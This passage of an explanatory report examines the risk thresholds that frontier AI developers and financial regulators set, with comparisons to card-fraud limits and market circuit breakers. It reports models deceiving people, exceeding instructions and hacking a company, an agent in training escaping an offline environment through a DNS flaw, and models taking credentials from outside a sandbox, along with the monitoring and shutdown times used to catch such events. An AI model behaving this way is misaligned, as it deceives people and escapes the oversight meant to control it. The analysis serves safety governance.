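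OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) describes the stages in detail. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model on computers cut off from the internet. During internal deployment, employees use it for real work, and it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. In the third stage, customers get it.

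Developers run models during research, before testing is finished, a stage that deploying firms never face. These runs can be large. OpenAI, for example, had 10,000 agents working together on one mathematical problem.

### Which capabilities count as dangerous

Developers publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which name the capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with such thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Most of the thresholds concern weapons, cyberattacks or AI research. AI research is included because a model that can do it could help build its own successors faster than people can check them.

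Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to reach the AI research threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five). The second is AI progress at twice both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, models' effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, so at double the rate it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9), as much as in two normal years.

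These figures are less exact than they look because they depend on an estimate of how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe. Anthropic concedes that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would conclude that a model had reached this level if it produced a research agent better than human scientists, or if new generations of models arrived in a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024 and kept that pace for several months.

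*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the second sign comes too late. Seven months would bring almost three years of progress at five times the 2024 pace, or 14 months of progress at Anthropic's doubled rate. OpenAI also hasn't defined a generation or "several months", and self-improvement was the only category in the GPT-5.5 safety documentation that no outsider evaluated. The critique proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold would be easier to verify, but someone would first have to time experts on tasks that take them months.

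Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework sets a similar level for a model that could automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. It relies on "early warning" tests meant to raise an alert before a model reaches that level.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research threshold | Replace the whole research staff, or double the rate of progress | Fully automate AI research | Automate the work of any team improving AI |
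| Figures | Cost within a factor of 5; twice the rate | One-fifth of the time taken in 2024 | None: "comparable" cost |
| Left to judgement | The rate without AI, and the cause of the speed-up | What counts as a generation, and how long is "several months" | What counts as comparable |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on a safety group's advice | Internal governance bodies |

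The frameworks contain hardly any figures for autonomy itself. Anthropic's threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a research category and sets no High or Critical levels for it. Google DeepMind looks for models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control.

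### What happens at a threshold

Anthropic separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that once models can automate AI research, every leading developer make a "strong argument" that users, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises specific work, such as logging all critical AI development and publishing risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed.

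Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to keeping its models' risk at an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development if it reaches the AI research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will get there soon. In November, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

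The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. If their case depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

The assessments are mostly expressed in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is "low". One reader could take "very unlikely" to mean 1 in 20 and another 1 in 2,000. The invoice firm avoids this ambiguity by requiring 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

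At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. OpenAI allows itself to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires that the change not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm.

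### The first model at OpenAI's Critical level

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold has had the most public test so far. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many" well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

After an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts told Fortune that the company's models appeared to have already reached this threshold. OpenAI had pledged to pause development at that level until it had better controls. It had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. The model mainly responsible for the hack was an unreleased research model of about Sol's size. Because the definition doesn't specify a number for "many", it is unclear whether one such hack was enough.

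On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a different model, Astra. It paused any work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, without waiting for proof.

By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning, a late phase of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that Astra was its first Critical model. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the release, followed two days later.

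OpenAI had published the capability threshold well over a year before Astra reached it, so the company could not have set it to fit the result. But it worked out many of the safeguards only in August, once it suspected that the model had crossed the threshold. Only 25 days passed between the first warning and the confirmation. Under the framework, development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so the length of the halt depends on how quickly the company can write that standard and how strict it makes the requirements.

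### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to go beyond its instructions in order to finish a task.

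Jackson reports no scores and no pass mark, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI set a pass mark before it saw the results. It may have, since it has a standing set of alignment tests. *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that the company supplements these with monitoring and with audits designed to provoke bad behavior. But the public explanation compares GPT-6.1 with its predecessors, which suggests that at least part of the standard was to be no worse than the last model.

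A relative standard like this becomes looser if even one poorly behaved model is released. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market when the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the model had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. For example, it created fake identities to deceive software developers. If OpenAI judged the next model against GPT-6 Astra, that model could carry out such attacks just as often and still pass.

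The decision shows that alignment tests can lead a company to hold back a product it expects to make money from. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, and some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects to leaving such decisions to any private company, because a competitor with the same test results might release its model anyway.

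OpenAI wants to move this kind of check earlier. On the day it cancelled the release, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A full safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument that aviation and nuclear power use, is still an aspiration.

### Figures fixed in advance

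The clearest numerical thresholds that developers have set for themselves are time limits. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, its monitoring system should issue an alert within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

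An incident tested these limits within five weeks. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty setting in DNS, the internet's address system, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work. An escape from an offline environment should presumably count as one of the most serious alerts, in which case staff missed the limit by about two hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

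The company now has a central control system that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and it is working to reduce that delay to zero. In September, a 35-second delay would have mattered little compared with the two and a half hours.

Anthropic's best-known threshold is also a time limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (work to make AI more powerful). He called this an experiment. Anthropic set the waiting period in advance, and its employees can easily check whether the company keeps to it.

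But a two-week waiting period isn't a release criterion unless the company also decides which findings would keep the model out of use afterward. Two weeks is also short compared with the time Anthropic has needed to discover some failures, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which it found after 72 days. Deliberate testing should find faults faster than a search through old records, but some faults appear only after a model has done a lot of work.

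Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures can keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company has to judge when the measures have caught up.

#### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the 3.1%

A company can also report a precise test result without stating a limit for it. Earlier in November, Anthropic had rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, the model used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

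Anthropic's scaling policy sets no maximum for such violations, so the company had no fixed limit to compare 3.1% against. It weighed the figure with other evidence and gave a rating of "low". It might have given the same rating at 6% and a different one at 15%, but no published rule specifies where the rating would change.

The drop from 39% is too large to be sampling error. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% means very little, because Anthropic would have needed about 60,000 scenarios per model to distinguish it reliably from chance. A deploying firm also shouldn't expect a 3.1% rate in its own use, because testers deliberately weakened the sandbox.

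### How researchers scored the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice among the 12 frameworks for each criterion. It was 54% overall.

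| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, for example with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, probably because companies can copy boards, auditors and risk officers from other industries, though few had done so. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail. The industry's best practices scored lowest for analysing risks, where they earned less than half the available marks.

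Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state the probability and severity of the largest risk it would accept, but found words such as "severe" and "acceptable" with no measurable definition. They also wanted thresholds in pairs that matched each level of danger to a required level of protection. As a hypothetical example, a developer might decide that a model able to complete 60% of a set of test cyberattacks must have safeguards that block 99% of attempts to misuse it. For Astra, OpenAI had described the level of danger in words and wrote much of the protection requirement later.

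The scores measure only what companies promise to do. The criteria follow an earlier proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the study, so readers who disagree with that proposal will give the scores less weight. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, after the study, so the 34% is for a document that no longer applies. Stelling and colleagues also objected that several companies measured their risk against their competitors', which could let standards fall across the industry. That warning has held up well, because Anthropic has since made such comparisons a formal part of its reasoning.

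A framework with numerical thresholds isn't necessarily strict. METR notes that xAI and the coding company Magic emphasise quantitative benchmarks much more than most developers do. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI accepted a model for release if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Although this threshold is specific and published, it would probably do little to reassure a customer.

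### Capability or probability of harm

The invoice firm based its thresholds on the likelihood and possible size of a loss. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers whether developers could do the same. A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm. For example, it might prohibit a model from raising the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 1 in 10,000. A capability threshold instead names something a model must not be able to do without extra safeguards.

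They thought risk thresholds were better in principle, because harm is what people ultimately want to prevent, but considered risk estimates too unreliable to base decisions on directly. They recommended that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, use this to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those in practice. The findings on risk tolerance suggest that most companies skipped the first step.

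The rule of three illustrates the reliability problem. To establish from experience alone that an event has a yearly chance below 1 in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 years without one. It therefore has to estimate the risk from guesses about how many people will attempt an attack, what share of them will use the model, how much it will help them and how much damage a successful attack does. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, their product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. A company eager to release its model could defend a number near the bottom of that range. A capability test, by contrast, produces a result in days, and a second team can repeat it.

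Capability thresholds don't specify how much risk a company accepts. Anthropic chose a cost factor of five for replacing its researchers, but its policy includes no estimate of how much safer the world would be with a factor of ten. Capability thresholds also miss dangers that come from what a model tends to do. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it deceived people and overstepped its instructions, and a model can do both without being more capable than its predecessor.

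Some researchers are trying to connect capabilities to probabilities. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, each divided into steps. Human experts, and language models playing experts, estimated how a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. The researchers then used repeated random simulations to combine these estimates into a range of losses. If this method became reliable, a developer could start from a tolerable loss and work back to the benchmark score at which it needs stronger safeguards, much as the invoice firm worked back from €100,000. The inputs are still largely expert opinion.

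### What the law makes developers publish

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including for models they use internally. They must describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities and how they assess them, but the law lets developers choose the values. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation. New York's RAISE Act will add a similar publication requirement once it takes effect.

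In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that divides each major risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and must explain which risks they consider acceptable. The code has stricter requirements than the Californian law for the form of a threshold, but signatories still choose the boundaries between tiers. They need to publish only a summary, and only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks.

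Britain has no such requirement. The AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it aims to help the industry develop best practice and is not seeking to mandate requirements.

Developers also keep their legal documents separate from their better-known policies. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 for SB 53 and the EU code. Its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently and go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's definitions in separate compliance documents. If either company broke a promise that appears only in its voluntary policy, California's fine for violating a published framework might not apply. The fine also gives developers a reason to word their legal frameworks cautiously, because a strict numerical limit is far easier to break than a promise to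 keep risk "acceptable".

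## Why regulators rarely give numbers

Most laws and guidance on AI let companies that train or use models set their own numerical thresholds. Regulators and the firms they supervise give several reasons for this, most of which have some merit. But financial authorities have faced the same difficulties with card fraud, bank capital and stock-market crashes, and have sometimes set numbers anyway.

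### Firms and uses differ

In its November framework for examiners, the OCC (2026) wrote that "each bank is different and may present specific risks and issues". The FSB's draft scales many of its controls to how much a use of AI matters to a firm, which it calls "materiality" but does not define. The industry group GFMA approved of the omission, arguing similarly that specific thresholds could conflict with the aim of flexible guidance and that firms are best placed to judge materiality themselves.

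The invoice firm's formula supports this argument for thresholds set in money. With an error rate of 0.5% and half of each wrong payment recovered, a €4 review paid for itself at €2,000. If another firm's agent had an error rate of 0.1% and the firm recovered 90% of each wrong payment, its break-even amount would be €50,000. A third firm, with an error rate of 1.5% and half of each wrong payment recovered, would break even at about €700. If a regulator set a €2,000 trigger for every firm, the second firm would spend €4 reviewing a €2,000 invoice to save an average of 16 cents, and the third could skip reviews of €1,500 invoices that would save an average of €9 each.

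The differences between the three firms are a good reason not to set the same amount for all of them, but a much weaker reason not to require a common method, because all three can use the same formula. A regulator could publish the formula and require each firm to calculate its own trigger from its own measured error rate.

### The technology changes faster than the rules

GFMA warned the FSB that rigid, technology-specific expectations "would quickly become obsolete". The OCC calls its framework a "living document" that it expects to update regularly. When US bank regulators revised their guidance on quantitative models in April, they excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving" (quoted in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an American Banker opinion piece).

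How quickly a figure becomes obsolete depends on what it measures. A required score on a particular benchmark might be useless within a year. A limit on money lost or hours of disruption lasts longer because it doesn't refer to the technology, and a €5,000 loss is just as bad for a customer whether a clerk or an agent caused it.

Fast change is also a reason to review a figure often. Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, suggested in its July 2026 response to the FSB that the FSB revisit its practices at least every 18 to 24 months, and after major incidents or jumps in capability.

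### Some bodies cannot bind anyone

The FSB's lack of binding power doesn't explain why its practices, which banks can ignore without penalty, contain no figures. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, has no legal power either, but in 1988 it set a minimum capital ratio of 8% that more than 100 countries later adopted. In 2015 the FSB itself called for the world's most important banks to have loss-absorbing funds worth 16% of their risk-weighted assets from 2019 and 18% from 2022.

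The OCC can write binding regulations, but it often explains what it expects of banks through guidance, which is not binding. In its *Statement Clarifying the Role of Supervisory Guidance*, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations, the agency says it intends to limit "numerical thresholds or other 'bright-lines'" in guidance and to make clear that any thresholds it does use are only examples. This policy applies to every subject the OCC supervises, so the agency would have had a reason to leave figures out of its guidance on agents even with perfect data about them.

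US agencies normally have to propose a regulation publicly and take comments before it binds anyone. A precise figure in guidance can have much the same effect without those steps, which is the problem the policy addresses. According to American Banker, the Government Accountability Office concluded that the 2011 guidance on models was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The April version sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC has said it won't criticise banks for not complying with it. If the OCC wanted a binding figure for agents, it could propose a regulation.

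### A published figure becomes a target or a safe harbour

People can evade a threshold by staying just below it. In the early 1970s, the United States began requiring banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. Some customers then split large deposits into smaller ones to avoid the reports, and Congress made this a crime in 1986. An official threshold for AI agents' payments would have the same weakness. It would be worse than a firm's private threshold in one respect, because a fraudster who knew the official figure could use it against every firm.

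A regulator can reduce the problem by setting a limit on a measured result instead of on each transaction. A firm can easily split an invoice to stay under a transaction limit, but it would struggle to fake its error rate for a whole quarter if an auditor checked a sample of the payments.

Firms can also treat an official figure as a safe harbour, a level at which they no longer need to think about the risk. GFMA raised a related worry that the FSB's case studies, though meant as illustrations, could create "de facto supervisory expectations". But firms can also misuse advice that has no figures. Better Markets argued that a voluntary menu could end up as a document that "validates whatever an institution was already doing".

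### Nobody has the loss data

There are no official statistics on agents' mistakes as there are on card fraud. The FSB's June case studies are much more exact about benefits than about failures. Freas, Werry and Simon summarise them for the law firm Skadden in *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption*. One insurer cut the time for an underwriting quote from 1–3 business days to about 45 seconds, and its AI tools produced six million lines of code in a year. The only error rate in their summary comes from a bank whose drafting tool extracted financial data with about 80% accuracy.

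RGP, a consultancy, complained in its response that the FSB had reported such benefits without sample sizes, comparison data or false-positive rates. Without those figures, a regulator couldn't use the reported benefits to decide how many errors are too many. Firms also lack shared categories for counting failures. GFMA asked the FSB to encourage a clearer classification of AI incidents that would separate, for example, a model whose performance has drifted from one an attacker has manipulated.

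US regulators have begun to address the lack of data. In April, the OCC announced that it and the other banking agencies planned to request information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. For now, the lack of data is probably the best reason not to set a common error rate. It is a weaker reason not to require firms to measure their own error rates, because those measurements would provide the missing data.

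### Responsibility should stay with the firm

The FSB's draft holds a financial firm accountable for what its AI does, even if another company built it. If a regulator set the payment size above which approval is required, a firm that lost money on smaller payments could blame the regulator.

A regulator can set a minimum legal standard and still expect more where the risks are higher. Drivers who keep to the speed limit in thick fog can still be liable for a crash, and supervisors can require a bank to hold more capital than the 8% minimum. An authority could likewise set a ceiling on unapproved payments and hold the firm responsible for choosing a lower one when its own risks call for it.

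Leaving the choice to firms works best when they bear the losses. The invoice firm loses its own money, so it has good reason to set its trigger carefully. A lender whose agent wrongly rejects an applicant may lose only a little interest, while the applicant may lose a home. Better Markets argued that firms have limited incentive to manage risks of this kind because the harm falls largely on others.

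### What the industry asked of the FSB

The FSB (2026) lists about 120 organisations and individuals that commented on the June draft. Most were banks, insurers, trade associations, consultancies or technology companies.

The main financial groups liked the draft's flexibility and wanted more of it. GFMA asked the FSB to ensure that authorities would not turn the draft's practices and examples into "prescriptive supervisory expectations". MFA, which represents hedge funds and other asset managers, asked the FSB to reinforce the practices' "flexible, non-prescriptive intent". UK Finance (2026) said it was writing to support clarity, not to propose additional requirements. GRIP's *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals* reported similar support from the American Bankers Association and the Institute of International Finance.

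JPMorganChase preferred "illustrative practices, rather than fixed technical requirements". It also wanted the descriptions to be "sufficiently concrete to support responsible implementation", a phrase that also appears in GFMA's letter. JPMorganChase said it supported many of the trade associations' comments. Because the letters overlap, counting them overstates the number of separate opinions.

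The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) objected to "inflexible, AI-specific checklists", which they thought would slow adoption and divert risk managers from more important work. Yet their letter also describes thresholds that banks already use when one agent oversees another. A person steps in when the agent's speed or use of computing power crosses a threshold. The groups don't want a regulator to turn such controls into a uniform checklist.

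#### Responses that wanted more precision

Better Markets found the draft clear but argued that "enforceability and specificity are where the gap lies". It wanted a strong presumption against full autonomy for any agent that handles customers' money, and firms would have to justify any exception.

In the draft, the FSB preferred firms to set performance thresholds in advance but conceded that this "might be harder" for agents. MSP Advisory, a consultancy, criticised this passage, replying that a trading desk that can't state its limits in advance isn't allowed to trade. It proposed requiring firms to write down what an agent may and may not do, its hard limits and the triggers for escalation before using it for important work. A firm that couldn't do this would have to use the agent for less important work.

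RGP supported the FSB's non-prescriptive approach but complained that "proportionality is asserted, not operationalized". It asked for a risk-scoring method, a worked example of risk tiers, a minimum version of the practices for small firms, and transaction limits for agents.

MSP Advisory and RGP may profit from stricter requirements, and the banks would save money if the requirements stayed loose. But none of the three critics proposed an amount, an error rate or a number of failures for the FSB to adopt. They disagreed with the banks about whether firms should have to set limits and how much help firms need to set them.

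#### Whether the letters changed anything

The FSB's final report gives no values for its approval triggers, which is close to what the banks wanted. But the June draft, which the FSB published before the comment letters arrived, had no values either. The FSB also says the feedback was one reason it strengthened its advice on agents, so it seems too simple to say that the banks weakened the text.

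JPMorganChase and GFMA had both objected to treating agents as "synthetic employees", and RGP had warned against taking the comparison too far. The order of events doesn't show whether they persuaded the FSB to drop the idea or whether its own members already had doubts.

### Fraud rates for card payments

EU law usually requires strong authentication for online card payments, which means customers must prove who they are in two independent ways, such as with a password and a phone. This prevents fraud but annoys customers, some of whom abandon their purchases. A payment provider may skip the extra check for payments that look low-risk if its overall fraud rate is within the limits set by the European Commission's Delegated Regulation 2018/389.

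| Largest card payment that can skip the check | Highest permitted fraud rate | Fraud per payment of that size at the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 13 cents |
| €250 | 0.06% | 15 cents |
| €500 | 0.01% | 5 cents |

The last column, the product of the first two, is only a rough guide because the fraud rate covers all of a provider's remote card payments, including those that customers authenticated. But it shows how the rule makes the permitted amount depend on measured performance. The invoice firm's formula does the same, since a lower error rate raises the amount at which review saves more money than it costs.

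The regulation also prescribes the calculation. The provider divides the value of its fraudulent remote card payments over 90 days by the value of all its remote card payments. It counts a fraudulent payment in full even if it recovers the money. If its rate exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row, it must stop using the exemption for payments of that size until the rate has stayed within the limit for a quarter. Auditors check the method and the reported rates.

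Payment companies had wanted this exemption, but it was not in the European Banking Authority's first draft in August 2016. The authority received 224 responses and added the exemption in February 2017, saying it did so in response to the comments. The numerical limit appealed to these companies because meeting it freed them from a more burdensome requirement. Banks might similarly welcome a figure that let them remove human approvals from a reliable agent.

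The rates haven't changed since they took effect in September 2019. A 2022 amendment to the regulation dealt with access to account information, not the rates. The rates may change in the next few years, because EU negotiators agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, and the European Banking Authority is to draft new technical standards under it.

### Circuit breakers for the whole stock market

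US stock exchanges stop all trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. Before 3:25 p.m., a fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, and so does a fall of 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The pause gives investors time to find out what is happening and brokers time to check whether their customers can pay.

The exchanges have had to revise the figures as the market changed. After the crash of 1987, they adopted triggers measured in points on the Dow Jones index. The first was 250 points, about 12% of the index when it took effect in October 1988. By October 1997 the index had more than tripled, but the exchanges had raised the first trigger only to 350 points, about 4.5% of the index. That trigger stopped trading on a day that few people would have called a crash. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year.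 In May 2010 the market fell more than 9% during one day and then recovered, without reaching the lowest trigger of 10%. The current percentages have applied since 2013 and stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

China's stock market circuit breakers show what can happen when thresholds are set badly. In January 2016 the country's stock exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5% and a full-day halt after a fall of 7%. Chinese shares moved that much fairly often. Because the two triggers were close together, investors had reason to sell when trading resumed after the first halt, before the second one stopped them from selling. The market hit both triggers on the first day and again three days later, when it was open for less than half an hour. China's securities regulator suspended the system after four days of trading and acknowledged that the triggers had pulled prices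 toward them.

### Making the firm choose the figure

Regulators can require a figure but let the firm choose it. The UK does this with impact tolerances for disruption, and a bank's board must approve each one. A bank may need two tolerances for the same service if both the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervise it. The PRA is concerned with whether a disruption threatens the bank or the financial system, and the FCA with harm to customers, which may begin sooner. Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios.

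The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee did set one tolerance itself. It expects the financial system to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due. One bank's missed payment can leave another short of money, so the committee couldn't let each bank set its own limit. But after a 2022 stress test involving corrupted data, the committee accepted that completing payments on time could sometimes do more damage than delaying them, because banks might spread the corrupted data.

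The SEC chose the middle option in 2010, when it wrote the market access rule that Knight Capital later broke. The SEC expected a broker to set each customer's credit limit after looking into the customer's business, finances and trading patterns, and to record its decision. It reasoned that brokers and their customers vary too much for one standard to fit.

The SEC made the limit compulsory but left its value open, whereas the FSB recommends triggers for approval of agents' actions and lets firms decide whether to have them.

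A required limit can still be useless if a firm sets it so high that it never takes effect or, like Knight, has a sensible limit that no software enforces. But a supervisor that sees the limits of 50 similar firms can at least ask a firm whose limit is ten times higher than the rest to explain it. The supervisor could also use those figures later to set a common limit.

### What the numerical rules have in common

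The card-fraud and stock-market rules share four features that make a common numerical threshold workable. An invoice agent has some of these features, and an agent that edits databases has fewer.

| | Common unit | Plentiful data | Standard calculation | Harm beyond the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU card-fraud rates | Euros | Billions of payments a year | Yes, in the regulation | Cardholders, shops and other banks |
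| US market-wide halts | Percentage fall in one index | Decades of daily prices | Yes, from a public index | All investors |
| Agent that pays invoices | Euros | Some, inside each firm | No | Usually little |
| Agent that changes or deletes data | None | Little | No | Depends on whose data it is |

The harm a payment agent does can be measured in money, but there is no common unit for the harm done by an agent that deletes records. Deleting 100 customer records may be a disaster or routine cleanup of a mailing list, so a regulator could count the deleted records and still learn little about the harm.

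Data on errors is hard to get, even when an agent makes many payments. The invoice agent makes more than 60,000 payments in a quarter, enough to measure even a low error rate if the firm knew which payments were wrong. Card fraud is easier to count because cardholders notice strange charges and complain to get their money back. Overpaid suppliers have no such reason to complain, so a regulator would have to specify how many payments firms must check at random.

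#### One agent with three error rates

The lack of a standard calculation may be the easiest gap to close, but it matters a lot. Suppose the invoice firm's 600 test invoices were worth €1.2 million in total. The agent overpaid three by €200 each and wrongly refused to pay another 12.

| What the firm counts | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments | 3 ÷ 600 | 0.5% |
| Wrong payments and wrong refusals | 15 ÷ 600 | 2.5% |
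| Money paid in error | €600 ÷ €1.2 million | 0.05% |

If a regulator set a limit of 0.1% without specifying the calculation, a firm could meet the limit measured by the value of payments but exceed it measured by their number. The EU avoided this problem for card fraud by defining both the numerator and the denominator. A regulator could do the same for payments made by agents without waiting for better technology.

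A regulator that set a number would also have to specify who may judge whether a payment was wrong. MSP Advisory warned that if a firm checks an agent with a second model from the same family, the two may share blind spots. The official rate would then omit any error that neither model recognises.

#### Harm that crosses firms

The invoice firm bears most of the cost of its own agent's mistakes, so a regulator has less reason to set its limits. A regulator has more reason to act when many firms' agents can fail together. GFMA opposes prescriptive rules, but it named correlated model failures during market stress as a risk that authorities might need to examine. MSP Advisory pointed out that controls could also fail together. If most banks check their agents with the same few models, they could all miss a fault at once.

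No single bank can observe how its agents' mistakes coincide with those of other banks' agents, so a bank that sets its own cap carefully could still contribute to a large combined loss. The case for common figures is therefore stronger for agents that trade or move customers' money than for agents that pay a firm's own bills. India's payment network fits this pattern. It has a common unit, handles payments for many banks, and caps what an agent may spend on someone else's behalf at ₹5,000 a payment.

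### What a fixed figure costs

A fixed figure has to be updated. The US threshold for reporting cash transactions was still $10,000 in 2023, when adjusting it for inflation would have made it more than $70,000. Banks were therefore reporting many transactions worth less in real terms than the original threshold. In Britain, instead of keeping a fixed limit of £100 for contactless payments, the Financial Conduct Authority has let card providers with strong fraud controls choose their own since March 2026.

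The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers warned that strict requirements for banks could shift activity to less regulated companies. This is a fair objection to a numerical threshold that applies only to banks, because the risk can move with the activity. The EU's fraud-rate thresholds largely avoid this problem because they apply to both bank and non-bank payment providers.

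### What the absence of a figure costs

Without a common figure, practice will vary from firm to firm. Some of that variation is useful, since firms have different error rates and customers, but some will only reflect how cautious a particular manager is. MSP Advisory argued that because the draft is voluntary, offers a menu of options and applies proportionality, any firm could justify adopting almost none of the practices. Large banks can pay specialists to calculate their thresholds, but small ones may have nothing to copy, which is why RGP asked for an example of the minimum.

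The lack of a figure also gives examiners more discretion. The OCC tells them to apply judgement, and Morrison Foerster notes that its framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks. But American Banker points out that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests and monitors its agents. One examiner might accept a €50,000 approval trigger while another objects to €5,000, and neither bank could have checked its trigger against a published figure beforehand.

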